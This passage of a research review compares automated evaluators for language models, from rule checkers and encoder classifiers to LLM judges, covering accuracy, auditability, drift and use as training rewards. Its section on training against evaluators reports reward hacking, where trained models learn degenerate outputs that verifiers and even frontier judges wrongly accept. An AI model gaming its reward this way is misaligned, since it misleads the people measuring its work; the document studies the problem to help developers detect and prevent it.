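In the multiple-choice results for BERT-as-a-Judge, the encoder's published accuracy of 97.7% measures its agreement with Nemotron's labels. Those labels matched human labels 96.8% of the time on average over the six benchmarks. Taking the human labels as correct, the encoder's true accuracy could be anywhere from 94.5%, if the 2.3% of items where it differed from Nemotron were all new errors, to 99.1%, if those differences all corrected Nemotron's errors.

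Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer a formula for estimating accuracy against human labels:

human accuracy = measured accuracy × agreement + (1 − measured accuracy) × (1 − agreement),

where agreement is the share of items on which people and the labeller agree. For multiple choice, this gives 0.977 × 0.968 + 0.023 × 0.032, or about 94.6%, which is almost the worst case. The formula assumes that the encoder is equally likely to match Nemotron whether Nemotron is right or wrong. The researchers say this fits their observations, but it may not hold generally. An encoder might depart from its labeller more often on ambiguous items, which are also where the labeller makes most of its mistakes.

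Labels from one model also affect comparisons between other evaluators, since a lead of a point or two for the encoder over Gemma may only reflect the encoder's training on Nemotron's verdicts. GPT-4o's labels were also slightly less reliable on the sets that matter most for transfer. Their kappa with human judgements was 0.91 on the hardest mathematics set and on general science, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 on three other mathematics sets.

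Human labels also contain errors. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 items on which people and Nemotron disagreed, they attributed 19% to a person misreading the answer and 17% to Nemotron misreading it. A third were open to interpretation. Laddha and colleagues produced labels with a program instead of a model, but this introduced errors from rule-based matching.

### A test that would settle the matter

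A convincing test would go as follows.

1. The developers fix the small evaluator, its prompt and its threshold before anyone collects the test data.
2. The testers choose kinds of task that were absent from its training, and collect answers from models released afterwards, including the strongest available.
3. A current large judge grades the same answers with the same information, including any reference answer or rubric.
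4. Several people independently grade the items on which the two evaluators disagree, without seeing either verdict. They also grade a random sample of the rest.
5. The testers report recall and specificity separately for each task and each graded model.

Most of the human work goes into the disagreements because the other items cannot affect which evaluator is more accurate. With accept-or-reject verdicts, both evaluators are right or both are wrong whenever they agree. The difference in accuracy is therefore

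share of disagreements × (share the large judge wins − share the small evaluator wins).

If the evaluators disagree on 5% of items and people side with the large judge on 60% of those, the large judge is more accurate by 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.40), or one percentage point. About 200 disagreements, from some 4,000 items, would be enough to detect this split about 80% of the time. Developers still need the random sample to estimate each evaluator's accuracy and to find errors that both make. Detecting a one-point difference for each combination of task and graded model would take about 200 disagreements per combination, so most developers could do this only for the few comparisons that affect a decision.

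## Whether an evaluator holds up when models are trained against it

When an evaluator only reports a score, it grades whatever answers a model happens to give. When the score is a training reward, the answers change in response to it. Most of the experiments described here use a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, the evaluator scores them, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

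push = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive push more likely and answers with a negative push less likely. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question and the evaluator accepts one. The accepted answer gets a push of about +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, just as if the accepted answer had been correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that the model needs only repeated rewards for this, not access to the evaluator's code.

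Over a whole run, training against an evaluator amounts to a very large search for answers that the evaluator wrongly accepts. In the experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the model wrote about 8,000 answers per step, or 3.7 million in 450 steps. A mistake that affects one answer in 100,000 would probably not appear in a test set of 2,000 answers, but it would appear about 37 times in those 450 steps, even if training didn't make it more common.

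### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A wrong rejection wastes a correct answer. If the evaluator rejects all eight answers in a group, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Wrong rejections usually do moderate harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, by Xu and colleagues, repairing a rule's wrong rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Models also learn to avoid some wrong rejections by changing the format of their answers, which does little harm.

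A wrong acceptance teaches the wrong behaviour, but how much damage it does depends on whether the model can bring it about. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this for LLM judges as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in an evaluator's scores mostly slows learning because it favours no particular kind of answer, whereas bias lets the model raise its score by producing more of the kinds it favours. Lv and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

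Egashira and colleagues, also in that review, built arithmetic checkers with deliberate faults. One checker accepted any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, and the model trained against it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When another feature earned the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. A model that solves 60% of its questions would lose reward by switching to a trick that works 50% of the time, but the same trick would increase its reward on questions it can hardly ever solve.

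### Training on mathematics with rules and small verifiers

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Hugging Face's Math-Verify, either alone or as the first stage of their hybrid verifier. The main runs used the DeepscaleR problems and took about three days each on 32 GPUs. As an independent check, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The table gives the best result from each run. The two mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks, and the science column shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

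| Source of reward | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then general-verifier (1.5B, fine-tuned) | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the researchers' own fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The model in the third row was prompted to grade answers but not trained to do so. Adding it to the rule raised the result by 2.3 points and the training time by about a quarter. The researchers then fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 grading examples. On answers the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, so the fine-tuned version should have been the better choice.

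After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The model being trained had begun to write outputs that did not attempt an answer, and the verifier accepted them. The 55.6 in the table comes from before this collapse, so it understates the harm. The rewards had also diverged from GPT-4o's grades by step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and by about step 200 on the science questions.

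Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes verifiers easier to exploit, but the training failures they describe all involve their own verifier. General-verifier, which is also fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, beat the rule on all three datasets. A likelier cause of the failures is that their verifier was fine-tuned on a strong model's ordinary attempts at problems, which would have taught it little about outputs that were not attempts.

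### Verdicts without written reasoning

Another run on DeepscaleR used xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict directly. xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of the independent check throughout the run. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose to 21.7% by the end, compared with at most 20.4% in the runs that used the verifiers in the table.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, a verifier that reasons before giving its verdict writes free text that a misleading answer can steer towards acceptance, while a direct verifier skips this step. Second, a direct verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant features. A verifier that learns to write whole explanations has much more to imitate and may pick up accidental associations between style and correctness.

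Both explanations are plausible, but this experiment can't confirm them. XVerify was twice the size of the verifier that failed, had different training data and was more accurate on the static test. A verifier can also hold up because the model being trained against it is too weak to find its faults. The untrained 1.5B verifier accepted many degenerate outputs when the researchers tested it directly, yet the training run that used it went well. They suspect that a stronger model would have found the weakness.

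### The same verifier with harder answers

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three sources of reward on two sets of problems. The first set, DeepscaleR, has mostly short numerical answers, while the second, their Principia Collection, has answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives the model's average score over their benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

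| Source of reward | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier (1.5B, fine-tuned) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepscaleR, the choice of evaluator changed the results by less than two points. On the Principia Collection, training against general-verifier made the model worse, even though that evaluator had agreed with people on 82.7% of the difficult items in Principia VerifyBench.

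The wrong answers that General-verifier accepted may explain the result. Its published precision and recall on that test imply that it accepted 69 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted the same number of correct answers but only 2 wrong ones. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. The results on DeepscaleR, where all three evaluators were also imperfect, suggest more narrowly that a verifier can be good enough for short answers but unusable for complicated ones. The damage also varied by benchmark, with accuracy falling from 12.5% to 0.4% on AIME 2024 but rising from 18.1% to 31.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

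### Open-ended tasks without a reference answer

Direct verdicts did badly when there was no reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps on rewards from the smaller judges, and used the gold judge to grade the results.

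Every model trained against a direct-verdict judge of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters eventually scored highly with that judge and poorly with the gold judge. A larger judge only delayed the decline in the gold judge's score and allowed a higher peak beforehand. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent the decline either.

Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, provided they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The gold judge's scores for models trained against them kept rising, and rose quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, they found that it had learned a degenerate strategy that fooled the gold judge as well. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, so the 8-billion-parameter model ranked above several much stronger ones on a public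 creative-writing benchmark. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not stop it.

The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha) with the outcome of training.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold judge's scores at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 0.88 | Low |
| Direct, 14B, with a rubric for each question | 0.90 | Low |
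| Reasoning, 4B, without the gold judge's reasoning | 0.85 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, with it | 0.86 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, with it | 0.89 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement also failed. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01 before rounding, but one failed and the other did not. A "high" result is not necessarily good here, because the gold judge gave high scores to degenerate outputs.

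Aggarwal and colleagues also believe that reward models are prone to hacking if they do not reason in writing, which seems to contradict the xVerify result. The difference may be due to the task, since xVerify only had to decide whether a short answer matched a short reference answer. A direct judge of open-ended answers has to reduce every aspect of quality to one number, so more irrelevant features can affect its score. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has compared the same direct and reasoning evaluators with and without a reference.

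These results also show a limit of the usual method for detecting hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family as a sign of hacking. This is a useful warning because a constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap. But if the trained model has found a weakness that both judges share, their scores rise together and the gap doesn't widen.

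### Rubrics and larger trained models

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rewards based on written criteria for medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B marking the criteria. Every 25 steps, three frontier models marked the same criteria again. The researchers measured how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly credited.

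| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria were wrong acceptances. That figure covers all its verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable to the share of wrong new credits, but it gave little indication of what followed. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving. The researchers repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the share of wrong new credits again rose by about 25 points.

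Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, frontier judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but frontier judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate. These preferences come from models, not physicians, but the same problem could affect any fixed list of criteria, including one written as code.

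Models can hack rules too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested a model's predictions but not the general rule it was supposed to infer. From about step 250, the reward rose without a matching improvement in the rules the model inferred. Incomplete unit tests did less harm in an experiment by Zhang. They inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Math-Verify held up on DeepscaleR because it almost never accepts a wrong answer there, and a looser rule would not have the same protection.

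### Choosing an evaluator for training

For short answers with a reference, the evidence supports starting with a precise rule and adding a small model only if the rule rejects many correct answers. Huang and colleagues recommend a direct-verdict model for that second stage. This is a reasonable first choice for mathematics, but the results of Liu, Yu and colleagues are evidence against extending it to open-ended writing, where neither a larger judge nor written reasoning was enough to prevent failure. For such writing, a developer should expect any judge to fail eventually and be ready to stop the training run.

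Counting an evaluator's errors is a poor way to decide which ones to repair. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, average accuracy was 84.0%, even though the checker's error rate was the same. Accepting an answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The results varied widely between runs and with the size of the training steps, but they support looking first for mistakes that the model can repeat across many questions.

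Developers can look for such mistakes before training by giving the evaluator empty, irrelevant or meaningless outputs, which ordinary test sets seldom include. Passing this test is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will hold up in training. In the AdvJudge-Zero study, which Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuning a judge on known weaknesses prevented the collapses seen earlier, but a fresh search found new weaknesses. Developers can also fix a specific fault by adding a check. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a general check on output style stopped an agent from fooling the verifier's LLM judge.

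A trial training run gives more direct evidence, provided it uses a model as capable as the one the developer intends to train and a check that does not share the evaluator's weaknesses. Published runs can't replace such a trial for frontier models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained one larger than 32 billion parameters.

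## What an auditor can and cannot inspect in each kind of evaluator

When a model earns high scores without doing the task, someone has to work out why the evaluator accepted its answers. Supporters of code and supporters of LLM judges both claim transparency, but the first group means that anyone can read the code, and the second means that the judge outputs an explanation with its verdict. An auditor may want to read the decision rule, reproduce a verdict exactly, explain a single verdict, find and repair a fault, or obtain the evaluator without relying on its operator.

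| Evaluator | Read the rule? | Reproduce a verdict? | Explain one verdict? | Find and repair a fault? | Obtain it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, step by step | Yes, in the code | Yes, if the developer publishes it |
| Program judge | Yes, but a committee is hard to follow | Yes, with the stored settings | Exact vote count, but no simple reason | Yes, but side effects need testing | Yes, if the developer publishes it |
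| Encoder classifier | No | Almost always | Only by testing changed inputs | Only by retraining | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights |
| Activation probe | The formula, but not what its inputs mean | Almost always, with the same model version | Which words raised the score, but not why | Only by retraining | Only with access to the monitored model's internals |
| Hosted LLM judge | Only the prompt | Not reliably | Written reasons, which may be wrong | By editing the prompt, with unpredictable effects | Only while the provider offers it |
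| Cascade | The threshold, and whatever each stage allows | Only for cases a fixed first stage keeps | Depends on which stage decided | Yes or no, depending on the stage at fault | Only if every stage is available |

### Reading the decision rule

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates interpretable models, which people can follow directly, from explanations added afterwards, which usually come from a second model that approximates the first. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A hosted LLM judge is usually a black box for both reasons. A small encoder with public weights isn't secret, but it is still too complicated, because nobody can follow 210 million parameters any better than 100 billion.

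A linear probe is a one-line formula, and an auditor can read every weight in it. But each weight multiplies one number in the monitored model's internal state, and that number rarely has a plain meaning.

String matches, unit tests and single program judges are interpretable in Rudin's sense. Committees of programs are harder to interpret. PAJAMA's committees have 8 to 21 programs, and each program combines several measurements and has its own threshold and voting weight. Rudin cites an estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Even the smallest committee reaches that limit before the auditor has looked inside any of its programs. A single program is easier to follow but usually much less accurate than a committee.

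An auditor can easily read an LLM judge's prompt, but the prompt alone does not determine the verdict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-answer pairs as right or wrong. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although accuracy seldom changed much.

A judge may also fail to apply a criterion in its prompt, so reading the criterion can tell an auditor little about how the judge behaves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 500 health conversations, each with one written criterion. For each conversation, a small model wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. Its verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. Some of the responses may not have differed as intended, and a larger judge would probably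 do better.

The overall verdict may not follow from the judge's own scores on individual criteria either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that these scores explained 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A developer can avoid this problem by having the judge score only the criteria and calculating the total in code. The auditor can then check the total, but still cannot see how the judge arrived at each score.

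Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, a test that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates. Rudin also argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences. Simple mathematical answers are close to that case, and a rule that parses formulas comes within a few points of a trained verifier on them. PAJAMA's programs trailed the best large judges on open-ended text, which is unlike structured data, so the trade-off is real there, at least with current programs.

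### Reproducing a verdict

A rule gives the same verdict on the same input as long as the auditor runs the same version of the code and its libraries. To reproduce a PAJAMA committee's verdict, the auditor also needs the committee's stored thresholds, voting weights and score ranges. When every program abstained and the researchers assigned a random verdict, the auditor could reproduce it only with the original random seed.

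An encoder or probe that runs on the auditor's own machine returns almost the same probability each time it scores the same item. Rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of items processed together, but this changes a verdict only when the probability is almost exactly at the threshold.

Hosted LLM judges are less repeatable, even with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four such judges ten times on the same items from standard benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped between runs, compared with 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and between 5% and 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that only about one item in eight was affected.

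Ayyagari suspects that the causes are rounding differences and the way the provider processes different customers' requests together, but did not test either. All four judges ran on one cloud platform. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of 13.6% at temperature 1.

Overall results are more stable than single verdicts. Gemini's leading groups of models were the same in all ten runs, while the top three or top five of the two Sonnet judges changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. When Feng and colleagues repeated their consistency test ten times with two open Qwen models, the overall inconsistency rate typically varied by less than 0.3 percentage points. An auditor can therefore often confirm a hosted judge's benchmark score approximately, but may be unable to reproduce a disputed verdict.

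If the first stage of a cascade is a fixed program, only the escalated verdicts can change. If the cascade escalates 30% of items and the large judge's verdicts flip 5% of the time, about 1.5% of all verdicts will flip. The real figure would probably be higher, because escalated items tend to be close calls.

### Whether a judge's stated reasons match its verdicts

Researchers can test a judge's explanations by adding an irrelevant detail to the prompt. If the detail changes the verdict, an accurate explanation should mention it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as a claim that a human expert wrote one answer or that one dated from 1950. The labels shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the explanations mentioned the labels.

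*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, with 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. It measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label than when the second text had it. On stories, labels giving the date as 2025 or 1950 shifted the judges' choices by 9 to 71 percentage points, but no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of its explanations. On factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, while the other four judges never did.

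These shifts give a minimum for how often explanations should have mentioned the labels. If swapping two labels changes the verdict, the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku showed a 71-point shift on stories, so accurate explanations would have mentioned the date at least 35% of the time, but none of Claude's did.

An explanation can also mention a label that had little effect on the verdict. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, although those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searches the explanations for bias would therefore miss some biases and find others that had little effect on the verdicts.

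There are good reasons not to conclude too much from these tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that influenced it. The judges were asked for only a brief explanation, which has to leave things out. They also gave the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced it. All of the judges are now old. But the omission still matters to an auditor, because an audit should find irrelevant labels that change verdicts.

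Written reasoning may be more informative when it comes before the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that a judge working in this order had already reached its verdict in the reasoning, and the final answer only copied it. A high probability for the words in that final answer is therefore not evidence to an auditor that the decision was clear, since another verdict may have been a close contender.

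The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from testing whether they help predict a model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that one model's explanations could help a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. The explanations therefore contain some real information about the model, even if they leave out important influences. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over reasons given after the answer, and explanations helped less when the predicting model was stronger.

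Developers can try to tie a judge's verdict to evidence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases with the same content. They gave the judges false labels for which summary came from a language model. When they then revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling the judges to work through a list of criteria hardly helped.

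A stricter procedure reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%. The judge first wrote notes with quotations for each criterion and could not edit them later. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determined the ranking. Part of the improvement came from ties, which the judge recorded for 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs when it saw no labels. Ties were the right answer for those pairs, but the test provides weaker evidence about summaries that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error, and the result may not hold for larger judges or other tasks.

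Asking a second model whether the reasons are correct is a weak check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three LLM judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. A program could check exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were little better than guessing at separating explanations that would lead to approval from the rest (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

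An even better check is to change the input and see whether the verdict changes. If a judge says it rejected an answer because a citation was missing, the auditor can add the citation and run the judge again. This also works for classifiers that give no reasons. When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues deleted the word "emergency" from a text, their probe's false alarm disappeared. Such a test shows that the word mattered in that text, but not how the classifier will treat the same word elsewhere.

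### Explanations added afterwards

A linear probe that averages over T tokens can be analyzed more precisely, because each token adds exactly (w · h_t) / T to the score, where h_t is the token's activations and w is the probe's weights. An auditor can highlight the tokens that raised the score most. But a token's activations also depend on the text before it, so the highlights show where the signal appeared but not necessarily which words caused it. Rudin makes a similar objection to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute."

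Other methods look for general rules in an LLM judge's behaviour. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) starts by explaining individual verdicts in the form "because of these features, despite those". One component proposes the features, another finds the important words, and a third checks that the features are causally grounded in the text. That check makes the result more trustworthy than the judge's own account, but it is still an explanation added afterwards, because the judge does not use the rules to reach its verdicts.

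Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace that model. If it matches 90% of verdicts, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the auditor may not know which ones. Even an explanation that matches closely can be wrong about which factors the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and whose workings are secret, with a simple model that used race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

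Even with access to a judge's internals, an auditor may not be able to tell what information the judge used to reach a verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes on the activations of 64 open evaluators. On pairs designed to mislead, the probes matched human preferences better than the judges' own verdicts did, so the activations contained useful information even when a verdict was wrong. The study does not establish whether the judges used that information. The probes' advantage largely disappeared on rubric tasks without misleading surface features.

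### Finding and repairing a fault

The strongest practical argument for program judges is that a developer can change the line that causes a bias. *Codifying the Judge* tested this with eight PAJAMA programs and pairs of responses of matched quality. The researchers swapped the order of the responses or changed one of them, for instance by adding headings and emojis, fake references or filler. They then had a coding agent, Claude Code, read the programs and remove scoring rules that might reward such changes. For example, it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings that end in a colon.

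In the table, a flip means the verdict changed, and the win rate is how often the altered response won. Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest average win rate of any LLM judge in the study.

| Change | Flips: programs before | Flips: programs after | Flips: Qwen2.5-14B | Wins: programs before | Wins: programs after | Wins: Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | – | – | – |
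| Rich formatting | 23.1% | 13.7% | 16.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% | 42.4% |
| Fake references | 20.3% | 17.3% | 18.2% | 47.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Gendered wording | 7.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 46.3% | 36.2% | 5.5% |
| Filler | 9.3% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.8% | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| Average | 12.1% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 39.8% | 35.6% | 24.6% |

The edits reduced the average flip rate from 12.1% to 7.6%. But the programs' advantage over Qwen2.5-14B comes entirely from the first row. The programs avoid order bias because they score each response separately, which would protect an LLM judge too. On the other four rows, the programs flipped an average of 15.1% of verdicts before the edits and 9.5% afterwards, the same as Qwen's rate.

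The edits made one measure worse, raising the heavily formatted response's win rate from 48.9% to 53.3%. That is still close to even, and a fair judge would choose each response about half the time because their content is equally good. Fake references and filler make a response worse, so a lower win rate is better for these, and the edited programs do nearly as well as Qwen on both. Most of the difference in average win rate comes from gendered wording. Qwen chose the response rewritten from a male-only perspective 5.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the edited programs.

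The coding agent's instructions also listed the four kinds of content bias that the test measured. The experiment therefore shows that developers can repair known faults, but not that reading the programs would uncover unknown ones. *Codifying the Judge* gives no accuracy figure for the edited programs, so it is unclear whether removing the bonuses made them worse at ordinary grading.

An encoder or probe has no such line to edit, so the developer has to add examples of the mistake, retrain it and test it again on everything, because retraining can change verdicts that were previously right. Editing an LLM judge's prompt is easier, but the effects are hard to predict. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and some of RAND's rewritten prompts made grading much less accurate.

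With a cascade, the auditor first needs a record of which stage made each decision. Repairing the first stage may change its confidence scores, and therefore which cases it escalates, so the developer has to set the threshold again.

### Obtaining the evaluator

Rules and program judges are easy to share because they are small text files that run on ordinary computers. PAJAMA's code is public. PAJAMA reports that programs written for one dataset could grade another with an average loss of 1.6 points, after labels from the new dataset were used to reset the thresholds and choose the best programs. An outside group could therefore reuse a published set of programs without paying for a model to write new ones.

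Outsiders can also run the encoder that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues published. Developers have more reason to keep safety classifiers private, because an attacker with a copy could try thousands of prompts against it without being noticed. An auditor would need the operator's permission to test a private classifier. For a probe, the auditor would also need the monitored model's activations.

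A hosted judge can become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older version during the study. Anyone who had relied on its verdicts could no longer rerun them there. An auditor can avoid this by using an open LLM judge and keeping a copy of its weights, although the judge's decision rule remains unreadable.

### When a readable rule measures the wrong thing

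A program can pass all five tests in the table and still be a poor evaluator. For example, an auditor can read every line of PAJAMA's programs for factual accuracy, but those programs cannot check whether a stated fact is true.

Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal that an evaluator measures only surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of the responses. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench. PAJAMA's programs matched 68% to 72% of the labels on the three datasets that involved human judgements. The datasets differ, so the comparison does not show that the programs measure only surface features, but it does make accuracy of about 70% weak evidence that they measure anything deeper.

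LLM judges have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and had people decide which edits changed whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Seven LLM judges, set to be similarly stable, changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of those edits. They gave the same verdict after 94.5% of the other edits. The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain.

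In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A team that wants to know whether summaries are useful may end up measuring their length and the number of facts they mention. The warning applies to LLM judges too, but the pressure is stronger with code, which can score fewer qualities directly. The Network advises teams to decide separately whether to automate grading, and to ask whether automation distorts what they meant to measure. A team can check this by listing, before it chooses an evaluator, some edits that should change the verdict and some that should not, and then trying both kinds on each candidate.

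## Keeping an evaluator accurate after it is put into use

An evaluator that was accurate at launch can become less accurate later, which is called drift. This can happen because the evaluator changes, for instance when the company that hosts it retrains the model, or because the answers it grades change while the evaluator stays the same. Regrading a fixed set of old answers will reveal a change in the evaluator, but not a change in the new answers, because the set contains none of them.

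### A hosted evaluator that changed and then closed

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It is a hosted classifier, not an LLM judge, but its users depend on the provider in the same way. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw warned that it would not announce every update.

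In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how toxicity scores had changed over time by rescoring old texts. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation, that researchers use to test whether models produce toxic text. Its original scores date from before September 2020. When the researchers rescored the set in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%.

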